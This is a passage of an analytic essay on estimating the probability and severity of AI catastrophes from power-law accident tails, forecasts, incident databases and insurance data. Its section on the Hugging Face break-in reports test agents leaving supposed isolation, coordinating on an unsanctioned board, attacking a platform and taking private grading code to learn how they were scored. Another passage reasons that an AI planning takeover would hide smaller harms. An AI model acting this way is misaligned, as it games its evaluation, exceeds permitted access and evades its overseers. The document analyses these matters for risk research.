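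Large events may also trigger processes that small ones do not, and Hanson is concerned about social collapse. A modern economy depends on many specialised systems, such as electricity, transport and water, and losing any one for long enough can bring down the others. People also have less reason to cooperate when they doubt they will meet again. Hanson notes that exponents tend to be lower for deaths than for money lost, and lower for money lost than for physical energy, as they would be if larger shocks did disproportionate damage. He accepts that other explanations are possible. An obvious one is that people are unevenly spread across the land.

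Collapse, like dragon-kings, would make the true tail heavier than a curve fitted to smaller events, but other processes would make it thinner. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) tracked the intensity of fighting within wars between 1946 and 2008. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, while wars between states had a persistent risk of escalating further. Extending a single curve for all wars would hide this difference, which matters most at the largest sizes. Collapse would not necessarily lead to extinction either. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* argues that extinction would be fairly unlikely even after a disaster that killed 99.99% of people, because about 800,000 would survive. That is thousands of times the number Hanson thinks necessary, although the survivors might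 be scattered around the world.

### Short and long extrapolations

The same nuclear curve is much more useful for a loss of $500 billion, three times the cost of Fukushima. It puts the chance of such a loss at 0.4% per accident and 17% over fifty years. Moving α by up to one standard error in either direction gives a fifty-year figure anywhere from 4% to 58%, which is a wide range but one that an insurer or a government could plan with.

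Such an accident is also physically plausible. Wind carried most of the airborne radioactivity from Fukushima out over the Pacific, and many reactors are closer to large cities than Fukushima was. A similar release could cause a loss three times as great if the weather were worse or the land in its path more valuable. That loss would still be far below the value of everything within reach of the fallout, so the cut-off hardly matters.

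The reliability of an extrapolation depends on more than its distance beyond the record. The solar storm was only 1.4 times the modern record, but the power law failed because it did not fit the strongest storms observed. A short extrapolation is reasonable when the curve fits the top of the record, the same process can produce the larger event, and the cut-off is well above the size of that event. An analyst can check all three conditions with data and engineering knowledge.

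These checks are no longer possible for events hundreds or millions of times larger than the largest on record. For nuclear costs, the answer depends on the cut-off. For wars, it depends on how the last survivors die, and for terrorism, on weapons that attackers have hardly ever used. Premise 2 is therefore reasonable up to a few times the largest recorded event, but at global scale the fitted curve contributes little to the estimate. This applies to low estimates as much as high ones, because a chance of 9 in a trillion relies on the same unsupported stretch of curve as a chance of 1 in 1,000.

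## Whether accident tails can give a probability for an AI catastrophe

The argument's third premise is that AI events come from the same population as past technological disasters, such as accidents at reactors, dams and chemical plants, and occur at a known rate. A forecaster who applies an accident curve to AI also assumes that AI harms grow in the same way as those accidents and stop at the same kind of limit. Any of these assumptions could fail while the others hold.

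### The reference class

Freitas-Groff defends using reference classes even for something as new as superhuman AI. He cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued in 1993 that forecasts based on similar past cases are usually more realistic than those built from the details of the case at hand. AI systems also have much in common with older technologies. Companies build and run them under commercial pressure, and poor testing or weak supervision can make them fail. Mines, tankers and reactors all have very unequal accident severities, so a heavy tail is a fair first guess for AI.

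It is difficult to get a probability for an AI catastrophe from accident tails because AI fits many reference classes. Freitas-Groff collected several and worked out what each implies about the risk of human extinction within fifty years of superhuman AI.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct by a far more intelligent species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
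| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | near 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Product defects are the class closest to the accident record, but Freitas-Groff warns that a faulty car part probably has little in common with an AI system pursuing the wrong goal.

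The figures for inventions depend more on the method than on history. No invention has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff combines this record with a standard statistical prior, which gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1) after n inventions without an extinction. A list of 81 inventions gives 0.61%, while grouping inventions into about seven broad categories gives 6%.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* ranks forecasts by how closely the process behind the future event resembles the one behind past events. Estimates for car insurance might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer uses for comparison. For a country leaving the euro, forecasters could defend using any of several quite different sets of past events. The essay considers extinction from AI far less comparable to past events than a euro exit is.

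This objection is stronger against the accident record than against some of the other classes. An AI system that plans and competes for resources is more like a rival species than faulty equipment. In comments on his report, Freitas-Groff concluded that *Homo sapiens* may have wiped out about one in 18 other human species, the Neanderthals, though a changing climate could also explain their disappearance. That comparison involves an intelligent competitor, but it rests on one possible case, whose cause is disputed.

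### Steinhardt's base rates

*Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, a post by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, lists 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the people alive at the time: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of forced labour and three natural disasters. The technological disasters he looked at all killed far fewer people.

He argues that a new technology cannot by itself raise the risk far above the historical rate, because people have invented many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale. A technology deserves more concern if it shares properties with the causes of past catastrophes. Those causes either began on a large scale, like a change in climate, or had a way of reaching it, as pathogens do by copying themselves and armies do by coordinating.

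An AI system can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and developers could train many systems to coordinate in groups far larger than the roughly 150 people that evolution prepared humans for. Steinhardt also sees reasons for optimism, since AI might help prevent famines or reduce unrest by making people richer. If he is right to compare AI to epidemics and wars, their history is the relevant one for AI risk, and the tail exponents for reactor and dam accidents have little bearing on it.

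Steinhardt's base rate is also less certain than it looks. Before allowing for AI, he estimates a 5% chance that some catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity in the next 25 years. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the post, he lists the 17 events that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. Only two of them killed a tenth or more: the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth. Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, and the deadliest of those, the Second World War, killed 3.1%.

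A maximum-likelihood fit to all 17 events gives an α of 1.4 and, at the rate since 1500, a 25-year chance of about 2%. A fit to the 11 events since 1500 gives an α of 2.7 and a chance of about 0.1%. The standard errors are large (0.3 and 0.8), but Steinhardt's α of 1 is at the heavy-tailed end of the range his list supports.

He then adds ten percentage points for AI, tripling the total to 15%. He bases this addition on his judgement of AI's properties, which the frequencies in the list don't measure.

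### The rate of AI events

An error in the incident rate distorts a long extrapolation much less than an error in the tail exponent, so a forecaster who had the right severity distribution could use a rough count of AI incidents.

The count also needs a denominator, and several are possible for AI. Freitas-Groff makes separate estimates per decade, per half-century and per invention. Steinhardt wonders whether catastrophes should be counted per doubling of the world economy, which has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the nineteen centuries before, but he sees no sign in his data that catastrophes have kept pace with these doublings. The choice matters more for AI because the number and ability of the systems in use change so quickly that a rate per year is soon out of date.

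A more basic problem is that the counted accidents may arise from a different process than an AI catastrophe would. A thousand recorded delivery robot crashes would give a precise rate for such crashes but would not help predict a takeover by superintelligent AI.

Expert judgement is the usual substitute, but estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament described in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record on other questions) gave 0.38%. Six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), considering AI as a possible precursor of existential risk, gave probabilities from 1% to 40%.

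Track records cannot show who is right about such small probabilities. The essay compares a hypothetical forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of outscoring the second.

### How AI harms grow

In the barrier model of nuclear accidents, damage grows because one safeguard after another fails. AI disasters could develop similarly. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide one route to an existential catastrophe into steps: an AI system causes real harm, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and society fails to recover. They argue that each step needs its own evidence. Extinction needs more evidence than the others, because people live in many places and circumstances, and some might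 adapt even to a global disaster.

The barrier model's constant chance of failure is doubtful if many institutions rely on the same AI model, because one fault could then disable several safeguards at once. Suppose five safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all five fail in 1 case in 100,000. If a shared fault also disables all of them in 1% of cases, all five fail in about 1 case in 100. But the first safeguard would fail 10.9% of the time instead of 10%, a change too small to detect in most accident records.

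A severity distribution of accidents does not cover some routes to disaster that involve no cascade of failures. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that misuse can begin with a system that works as intended, and that people could gradually hand over authority to AI, without any accident, until they can no longer take it back.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, proposes a different mechanism based on catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps. A control parameter c, which might represent computing power, a system's degree of agency or the intensity of attacks on it, varies at random. The system stays in a safe state with zero loss while c is below a threshold c₀. Above c₀ it moves to a new state, and the loss Y depends on how extreme that state is. Perrier concludes that the chance of a very large loss is practically the same as the chance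 of crossing the threshold, and that the losses follow a power law.

The paper's equations do not support both conclusions. The first requires that

P(Y > y) = P(c ≥ c₀ + η(y)),

where the offset η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. But the formula later derived for η(y) is a power of y that grows without limit, so larger losses require the parameter to go ever further past the threshold.

If the loss is proportional to (c − c₀)^k, where k is a positive constant, its tail comes from the tail of c. When k = 1, an exponentially distributed c gives exponentially distributed losses, and losses follow a power law only if c does. If the loss is instead proportional to (c − c₀)^(−k), it is infinite at the threshold c₀ and smaller beyond it. Almost any smooth distribution of c then gives a power law with α = 1/k, though the chance of a loss above y still falls to zero as y grows. This second case also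 implies that a system that barely crosses the threshold does more harm than one that goes far past it, which is hard to believe of AI.

The model contains no measurements. Perrier assumes that a threshold exists, that c varies around it, and that the loss follows a particular function. He describes what c represents as an open question. His worked example does not include the jump, because the new state starts at zero and grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold.

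A simpler version of the idea still makes sense. If crossing the threshold always causes a loss of at least L, then the probability of exceeding any given loss below L equals the probability of crossing. The survival function is therefore flat up to L, unlike that of a power law.

### Copies and caps

The energy, material and people at one site limit how severe most physical accidents can be, and putting an AI system in charge of a dam or an aircraft does not raise those limits. The accident record is therefore a reasonable guide to how severe such accidents could be, but not to how often an AI operator would cause them.

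Copying software can also raise the maximum death toll from a fault. If a braking fault in one car can kill five people, the same fault in an update installed in ten million cars could kill up to 50 million. That would require all the cars to fail before anyone could switch them off, so the true limit is probably much lower. But nobody can work it out from past crashes, because each involved only a few vehicles.

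Copies still need computers, electricity and some means of affecting the physical world. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that intelligence alone is not enough for an autonomous AI catastrophe, and list capability, access and persistence among the conditions. These constraints depend on how people deploy the systems and can change within a few years, much faster than the number of people below a dam usually changes.

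For a system that can act in many places at once, the only certain cap on deaths is the size of the human population. Grilo expects the tail to bend downwards before this cap, as he found for conflict deaths. But a survival function can also stay high up to the cap and then drop straight to zero, which would happen if a disaster strong enough to kill most people usually killed everyone.

### The 239% calculation

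Grilo and another forum writer disagreed on this point. The other writer had guessed a 30% chance of AI causing human extinction and perhaps a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. Grilo multiplied the two to get a 6% chance of extinction within the decade. He then assumed an α of 1.6, the average from power laws fitted to battle deaths per war, which makes a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity about 40 times as likely as one that kills everyone. If extinction has a 6% chance, the smaller disaster would have a 239% chance, which is impossible.

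The two assumptions are logically compatible, because the 239% is close to an expected number of events, which can exceed one. If disasters occur independently, a 6% chance of extinction implies about 2.5 disasters in ten years that kill at least a tenth of humanity, and a 91% chance of at least one. But neither writer believed that such a disaster was nearly certain, so they still had to give up one of the assumptions.

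Grilo gave up the 6% figure and put the ten-year risk of extinction below one in a million. In another discussion, he explained that he starts from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies an annual extinction risk of about one in a million. He then lowers that risk tenfold because he thinks people have AI development under tight control. A critic replied that there was no significant technology for 99.99% of the past million years.

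The other writer abandoned the power law because he thought superintelligent AI would most likely kill everyone or no one. He argued that power laws might describe deaths from many causes combined, but not deaths from superintelligent AI alone. He gave a chance of about 1 in 1,000 to an AI disaster that kills roughly a tenth of humanity, for example after a country hands its nuclear weapons to an AI system. Grilo replied that he had meant a tenth or more, which includes extinction. On the all-or-nothing view, that probability is only slightly above 6%.

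They could also have kept both the 6% and the power law but changed the exponent. Lowering α from 1.6 to 1 reduces the implied chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity from 91% to 46%, and lowering it to 0.5 reduces the chance to 18%. Published exponents for wars run as low as 0.41, so even someone who thinks AI disasters resemble wars need not accept 1.6. *The curve of AI death*, which starts from a power law, says the curve for AI could be "spikier" than usual.

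The calculation is still useful for checking whether estimates are consistent. Anyone who gives extinction from AI a probability of several per cent must either expect smaller global disasters to be quite likely or explain why probability falls so little as severity approaches extinction. The all-or-nothing view is one such explanation, but it depends on an argument about how superintelligent AI would behave, and there is no data on that behaviour.

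### From forecasts of small disasters to extinction

Grilo also estimates a 0.004% chance of human extinction from an AI malfunction before 2100. He fitted a power law to predictions of small AI catastrophes on the forecasting website Metaculus, rather than to records of actual events, and extended the curve to the death of everyone alive.

Two Metaculus forecasts quoted in *Probability of AI caused disaster* allow a similar calculation. Forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 25% chance that one would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. If such events occur at a constant rate, these probabilities correspond to 1.61 and 0.29 expected events. A tenfold rise in deaths therefore makes an event 5.6 times rarer, which gives an α of 0.75. Extending this power law to eight billion deaths,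 and the period from about seven years to 75, gives a 0.002% chance of extinction by 2100, half of Grilo's figure.

The result depends on reading the forecasts as forecasts of deaths. Between the two questions, the number of deaths rises tenfold, but the damage rises 200-fold. If forecasters were mainly thinking of money, α is 0.32. At $10 million per death, the value used in a question on the betting site Manifold, extinction is equivalent to $80 quadrillion of damage. The same two forecasts then give a 4.5% chance of extinction by 2100, about 2,000 times the estimate based on deaths.

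Metaculus forecasters also seem to reject the straight-line extrapolation. They gave a 33% chance that some disaster would kill at least a tenth of humanity this century, and a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if one did, which implies a 13% chance of such an AI disaster. The curve through the smaller disasters, read as deaths, gives 0.012%. A Samotsvety forecaster who consulted Metaculus in October 2024 cited 5%, still about 400 times the curve's figure. Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the questions about small disasters require a malfunction and the question about large ones does not.

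They also gave a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe of that size would kill at least 95% of humanity. With an α of 0.75 that chance would be 19%, and with 1.6 it would be 3%. The forecasts therefore fit a distribution with an unusually large share of its probability near the cap. They are no more reliable than the other forecasts, but they do not support an extinction estimate from a curve that contradicts them near the cap.

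Uncertainty about which curve to use matters here too, as Grilo's correspondent pointed out. Giving 1% weight to an estimate of a 6% chance of extinction in ten years adds 0.06 percentage points to the overall probability, 15 times Grilo's figure for the rest of the century.

### Whether smaller disasters would come first

If all AI disasters came from one power law, the first would almost certainly not be a very large one. With an α of 1, there would be 800,000 disasters that killed at least 1,000 people for every one that killed at least 800 million, about a tenth of humanity. With an α of 0.5, there would still be about 900. So if α is at least 0.5, the chance that the first AI disaster to kill at least 1,000 people also kills a tenth of humanity is at most about 1 in 900.

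The all-or-nothing view offers no such reassurance. Other estimates fall between the two views. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* gives a 14.3% chance of a catastrophe related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, from which humanity recovers, and an 11.7% chance of one from which it does not. For catastrophes in which people lose control of the AI, the chances are 3.3% and 5.7%, respectively. If these estimates are right, a recoverable disaster is only slightly more likely to come first than an unrecoverable one.

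*Probability of AI caused disaster* predicts that severity will rise gradually, because people will steal, leak or openly release AI models, and careless or malicious users will cause incidents that grow as the models improve. But the post notes that strict security could prevent notable incidents, and so remove the warnings they would provide, until an AI system was capable enough to defeat it. By then, the system could probably do great damage.

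Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe from accident tails depends on small and large disasters having the same causes, and on AI systems becoming able to do limited harm well before they can do global harm. Both conditions are plausible for misuse and ordinary malfunctions, because many people use many systems of differing ability. Smaller disasters of these kinds should therefore come first. The conditions are much less plausible for a deliberate takeover by an AI system. Unlike a dam, a system that could plan a takeover would have a reason to avoid smaller harms that might expose it.

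How reassuring a period without disasters should be depends on the same assumption. Ten years without an AI disaster that killed 1,000 people would rule out, at the 95% confidence level, a rate of such disasters above 0.3 a year. Under a single power law with an α of 0.5, the rate of disasters that kill a tenth of humanity would then be below about 1 in 3,000 a year. For someone who expects AI to cause either a global catastrophe or no major disaster at all, the same ten years would be almost no evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

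### Three uses of the accident record

A point estimate is the most ambitious and least defensible use of the accident record. If AI causes one accident a year with at least ten deaths, the published exponent of 0.43 for hazardous transport outside the rich countries gives a 2% chance that one of these accidents kills at least 800 million people in the next fifty years. The published exponent of 2.16 for China's chemical industry gives a chance of less than 1 in 10^15. The record does not show which exponent is closer to the one for AI.

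Setting an upper bound on the risk from AI takes less precision than estimating the risk itself, but the data must still come from comparable technologies. Freitas-Groff calculates that if each of his 81 threatening inventions had carried a 5.5% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have had only a 1% chance of surviving them all. This limits the average risk of the inventions, but any one of them could have been much more dangerous. If eighty were harmless and one had a 50% chance of causing extinction, the average risk would be 0.6%, and humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving them all. An upper bound for AI therefore requires a separate argument that AI is no more dangerous than earlier inventions.

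Accident records cannot give a lower bound on the probability of a global AI catastrophe, because a physical limit or a successful shutdown could keep accidents from reaching that scale. They can support a lower bound only for disasters of familiar sizes. If AI systems take over the running of dams and tankers without making them safer, accidents like those already on record will continue.

The accident record is most useful for supporting the weaker claim that future harm could exceed past harm. That claim requires a heavy tail and a maximum possible harm far above any seen so far, and both are plausible for software that many institutions share.

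The growth of AI use strengthens the point. Suppose the next few years bring nine times as many harmful AI events as all the years so far. If all the events come from one distribution, there is a 90% chance that the largest is still to come, whatever the distribution's shape. If that distribution is a power law with an α of 1, there is a 47% chance that the largest future event will be at least ten times as large as the current record, compared with 8% if α is 2.

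## What AI incident and loss records show about severity

Tail exponents vary too much across other industries to provide a usable estimate for AI. AI's own incident record would be a better source if a tail could be fitted to it, but that requires a measured quantity, such as deaths or dollars, for at least about fifty events above a threshold. Public databases now list well over a thousand AI incidents, but most of their severity data are scores in ordered categories.

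### What the databases count

Contributors build the AI Incident Database largely from news reports. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the database's editors count any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor calls an event an incident only if it led to harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could have. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and nobody follows it, the event could therefore be an incident in the first database and a hazard in the second.

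*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about their causes and the extent of their harm is unavoidable. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) used 1,498 incidents. Many AI harms go unreported, so that count is best read as a lower bound. As with other accidents, minor failures are probably the least likely to make the news.

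The incidents also have very different causes. Malicious actors are involved in 567 of the 1,498 incidents, while 314 are classed as safety failures and limitations of AI systems. Most of the rest concern discrimination, misinformation or privacy. A single curve fitted to all the incidents would therefore combine different kinds of events, such as frauds and malfunctions.

### Severity scores

The AI Incident Tracker, a project at MIT, uses language models to score the database's reports for ten types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy. The exported data include separate scores for direct, indirect and inferred harm of each type, so each incident has 30 scores.

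These scores are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unspecified amount. Suppose each step up the scale is ten times rarer than the last. The exponent α is 1 if each step also means ten times as much harm, but 0.5 if it means a hundred times as much. The scores are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine α.

Published boundaries between the categories help only a little. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a five-point scale on which "substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses. "Severe" harm runs up to a million deaths or from $100 million to $10 billion, and "catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths or $100 billion. (These boundaries leave losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a category.)

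Suppose 100 incidents are at least substantial and ten of those are at least severe. The threshold for severe harm is 100 times the threshold for substantial harm, whether in deaths or dollars, so a power law fitted to the two counts has an α of 0.5. Under that power law, each of the 100 incidents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being catastrophic if the scores represent deaths, or 1 in 316 if they represent dollars. The two counts cannot be used to test whether severity follows a power law, because some power law will always match them exactly.

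The scores are also unreliable. Two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several language models matched the reviewers' eventual consensus at least as closely as the reviewers had matched each other, but the reviewers' agreement was low, and ten incidents are a small sample.

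Even rare rating errors can distort a tail. Suppose 10 of 1,000 incidents did at least a hundred times the threshold amount of harm, which implies an α of 1. If raters wrongly move 2% of the others into that group, it grows to about 30 and α drops to 0.76. An event a million times the threshold then looks 27 times as likely as it is. MIT notes that language models' ratings sometimes cluster in a narrow part of the scale, which can cause the opposite error.

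Freitas-Groff fitted curves to harm in the AI Incident Database, but none passed a statistical test. *RiskNet* (2026) reports a power law for the number of news reports about each AI incident. Its dataset groups about 265,000 reports into 54,386 incidents, and the fitted exponent is 2.53. If this is a density exponent, as is usual for such fits, α is 1.53, and incidents with at least ten times the coverage are 34 times rarer. Coverage is a poor measure of harm, because a fake video of a politician can make headlines around the world without injuring anyone, while a faulty medical decision may never make the news.

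### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

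The severity of this event depends on whether it is measured by deaths, cost or, as one also could, the degree of lost control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still contain it. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and does the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

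Definitions of loss of control differ. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any AI system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, includes only cases in which people have no clear path to regaining control.

| Measure | Place of the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Deaths | Not on the scale, since nobody is known to have died |
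| Cost, on the scale used by Saeri and colleagues | Substantial if it cost $5 million, severe if it cost $500 million |
| Lost control, according to Stix and colleagues | Probably a deviation, the lowest degree |
| Lost control, according to the Senate bill | A loss of control |
| Lost control, according to the Singapore Consensus | Not a loss of control if people could still stop the agents |

The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over the attack. The total cost may not be known for years, because it would have to include any damages awarded as well as the repairs. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy for the degree of lost control when they placed twelve published scenarios on their chart, so the two measures are not independent.

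An analyst would also have to decide how many events to count. The break-in could count as one event or as 700 attacks. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, that five agents also ran commands on its own research computers on 19 July and retrieved private grading code. That could be part of the same incident or a separate one. Splitting one large event into many small ones raises the event rate and makes the tail look thinner. Insurers face the same problem when they write aggregation clauses, which determine when several losses count as one.

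None of these measures shows how much worse the break-in could have been. Nuclear engineers can estimate this for a near miss because they have a model of the barriers that remained. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that near misses involving AI are poorly documented.

### Insurers' evidence

Insurers need to know how losses are changing even if they cannot fit a curve to them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. The incident index averages entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and two sets of abuse and moderation figures, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The usage index combines business spending with the numbers of users, messages and units of text processed. Incidents grew 3.8-fold and use grew 19-fold,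 so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Leaving out any one series gives a fall of between 69% and 89%.

The 80% is not a fall in the accident rate, because the incident index includes account bans, which can increase when a company enforces its rules more strictly. The paper calls the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions. The number of incidents per year, which is what a forecast needs, nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025.

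The evidence that the largest losses are growing consists of examples. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and a ruling later required the airline to honour it. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, claiming it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements by Google's AI search feature. According to the paper, wrongful death suits against AI companies could each settle for millions or tens of millions. Some of these figures are claims or predictions, so they are not comparable with paid losses.

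The largest loss should grow as incidents become more common, even if the tail stays the same. Under a power law, the typical size of the largest of n events is proportional to n^(1/α). A 3.8-fold increase in incidents therefore raises that size 3.8-fold if α is 1 and 14-fold if α is 0.5. A thickening tail would mean that α had fallen, which a handful of examples cannot establish.

Insurers' claims records could eventually provide the missing loss figures, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* urges the industry to pool them. But as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither covered nor excluded AI explicitly, so insurers may pay for AI losses without recording them as such. Many lawsuits also end in private settlements, often years after the event.

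Claim records also understate losses above the policy limit, because the insurer pays no more than the limit. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, measured the effect of such a cap on simulated costs from a lognormal distribution. When 20% of the costs exceeded the cap, a fit that treated the capped figures as the true costs underestimated the mean of the log costs by 18% and their standard deviation by 24%. In the true distribution, 1 cost in 2,200 is at least 74 times the median, but the biased fit puts the chance of a cost that large at about 1 in 1.4 million. Treating each capped figure as a minimum corrects nearly all the error, but only if the assumed distribution still holds above the cap.

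Gomes also considers what he calls catastrophe risk, in which many customers' losses become extreme together. He finds too little loss history to estimate how often this happens, and suggests calibrating the risk on cloud outages and faulty software releases instead. His catastrophes are commercial, such as a flaw that makes a model use more computing power for every task and so raises costs across all of a seller's subscriptions at once. For an AI disaster that kills a large part of humanity, insurers have no loss history at all.

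### Scenarios with loss estimates

Insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. A US government programme for terrorism insurance asked them to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. The insurers estimated what they would have to pay for property damage, lost business and injured workers. The programme did not ask them to estimate how likely the attack was.

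*Dark Speculation* proposes a similar process for AI, with probability estimates added. One group writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters estimates its probability over a given period and the loss it would cause. The organisers combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and commission another scenario, so that each round covers some possible events no one had imagined before.

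Nuclear insurance gives some reason to trust underwriters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude, and their figure is also close to the American core damage rate for that decade, about once in 500 reactor-years. But the insurers were estimating frequency, not severity, and they could send engineers to inspect the plants, whereas AI systems and their uses can change considerably during a one-year policy.

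Adding up the probabilities of all scenarios at or above each loss level gives a rough exceedance curve. For example, if underwriters give an annual chance of 1% to a $1 billion loss, 0.1% to a $50 billion loss and 0.01% to a $1 trillion loss, the chance of losing at least $50 billion is about 0.11% a year. The expected annual loss is $160 million, of which the trillion-dollar scenario contributes $100 million. If that scenario's probability were 0.1% instead, the expected loss would be over $1 billion, so the estimate depends mostly on the scenario that underwriters know least about.

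The probabilities also depend on how broadly underwriters read each scenario. A bomb on a particular corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so the scenario has to represent a class of attacks, and the method's results vary with the size of that class. If two scenarios represent overlapping classes, adding their probabilities counts some events twice.

The mathematical model in *Dark Speculation* assumes that losses have a finite average and a moment-generating function, a formula from which one can derive the average, the variance and so on. Heavy-tailed distributions have no such formula, so the model does not cover them. Setting a maximum loss would fix this, but the expected loss could then depend heavily on the maximum the analyst chose, as it does for nuclear accidents.

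### The Delphi study

Expert estimates are another substitute for loss data. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous estimates, see the others' reasoning and can then revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 AI experts, who rated 24 risks over the next five years. Assuming companies and governments carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Assuming cost-effective safeguards, the experts lowered that figure to 12% but still gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

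"Catastrophic" here includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy, so the 21.5% is not the chance of a million deaths. Fukushima, at $166 billion, would qualify on cost alone. At $10 million per death, a million deaths are equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

The 21.5% figure is even further from the chance of a civilisation-scale event. Even if all 21.5% referred to deaths, the chance of an event that kills 800 million people within the five years would be about 0.9% with α = 0.5 and 0.03% with α = 1. We cannot tell from the study which exponent to use. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, as Saeri and colleagues note, but different people made those forecasts.

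The estimates for separate risks cannot be added together either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the risks always occurred together, it could be as low as the largest single estimate, 21.5%. The experts did not estimate this combined chance, and several of the risks overlap. For instance, an AI-assisted biological attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

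The study reports a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the highest figure. The interval reflects uncertainty about the average opinion of such experts. It does not mean the true risk has a 95% chance of being in that range, since all the experts could be wrong in the same direction.

### Unsolved problems in risk modelling

Risk modelers try to improve on direct estimates by breaking a disaster into steps. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that multiplies the frequency of attempted attacks by the chance that each step succeeds and by the resulting harm. Analysts start from historical data where they exist, then ask experts how much AI changes each number.

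Most such models treat the steps as independent. If an attack has five independent steps, each with a 20% chance of success, its overall chance of success is 1 in 3,125. If one AI capability decided the outcome of all five steps, the chance would be 1 in 5. A model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairs that could be related, and few data exist for estimating any of those relationships.

Checking the results is harder still because the AI catastrophes that these models describe have not happened, whereas an insurer can compare a flood model with past floods. Reports of smaller incidents often disagree about the damage and leave out what the AI contributed. As criminals use AI more routinely, recent attacks that did not involve AI will also become harder to find for comparison.

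Some researchers use language models in place of scarce human experts. The workshop's participants were interested but divided, because the models might reproduce errors in their training data. Using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is also somewhat circular.

Another proposal is to average several risk models, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to models that predicted past weather well. There are no comparable results for AI catastrophes, so the weights would also be a matter of judgement.

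According to Jackson and colleagues, how good a model needs to be depends on its purpose. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage but agree that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another, and that is enough to decide which safeguard to fund first. Setting a limit on acceptable risk requires an upper bound, but most current models cover only some of the possible scenarios, so at best they provide a lower bound.
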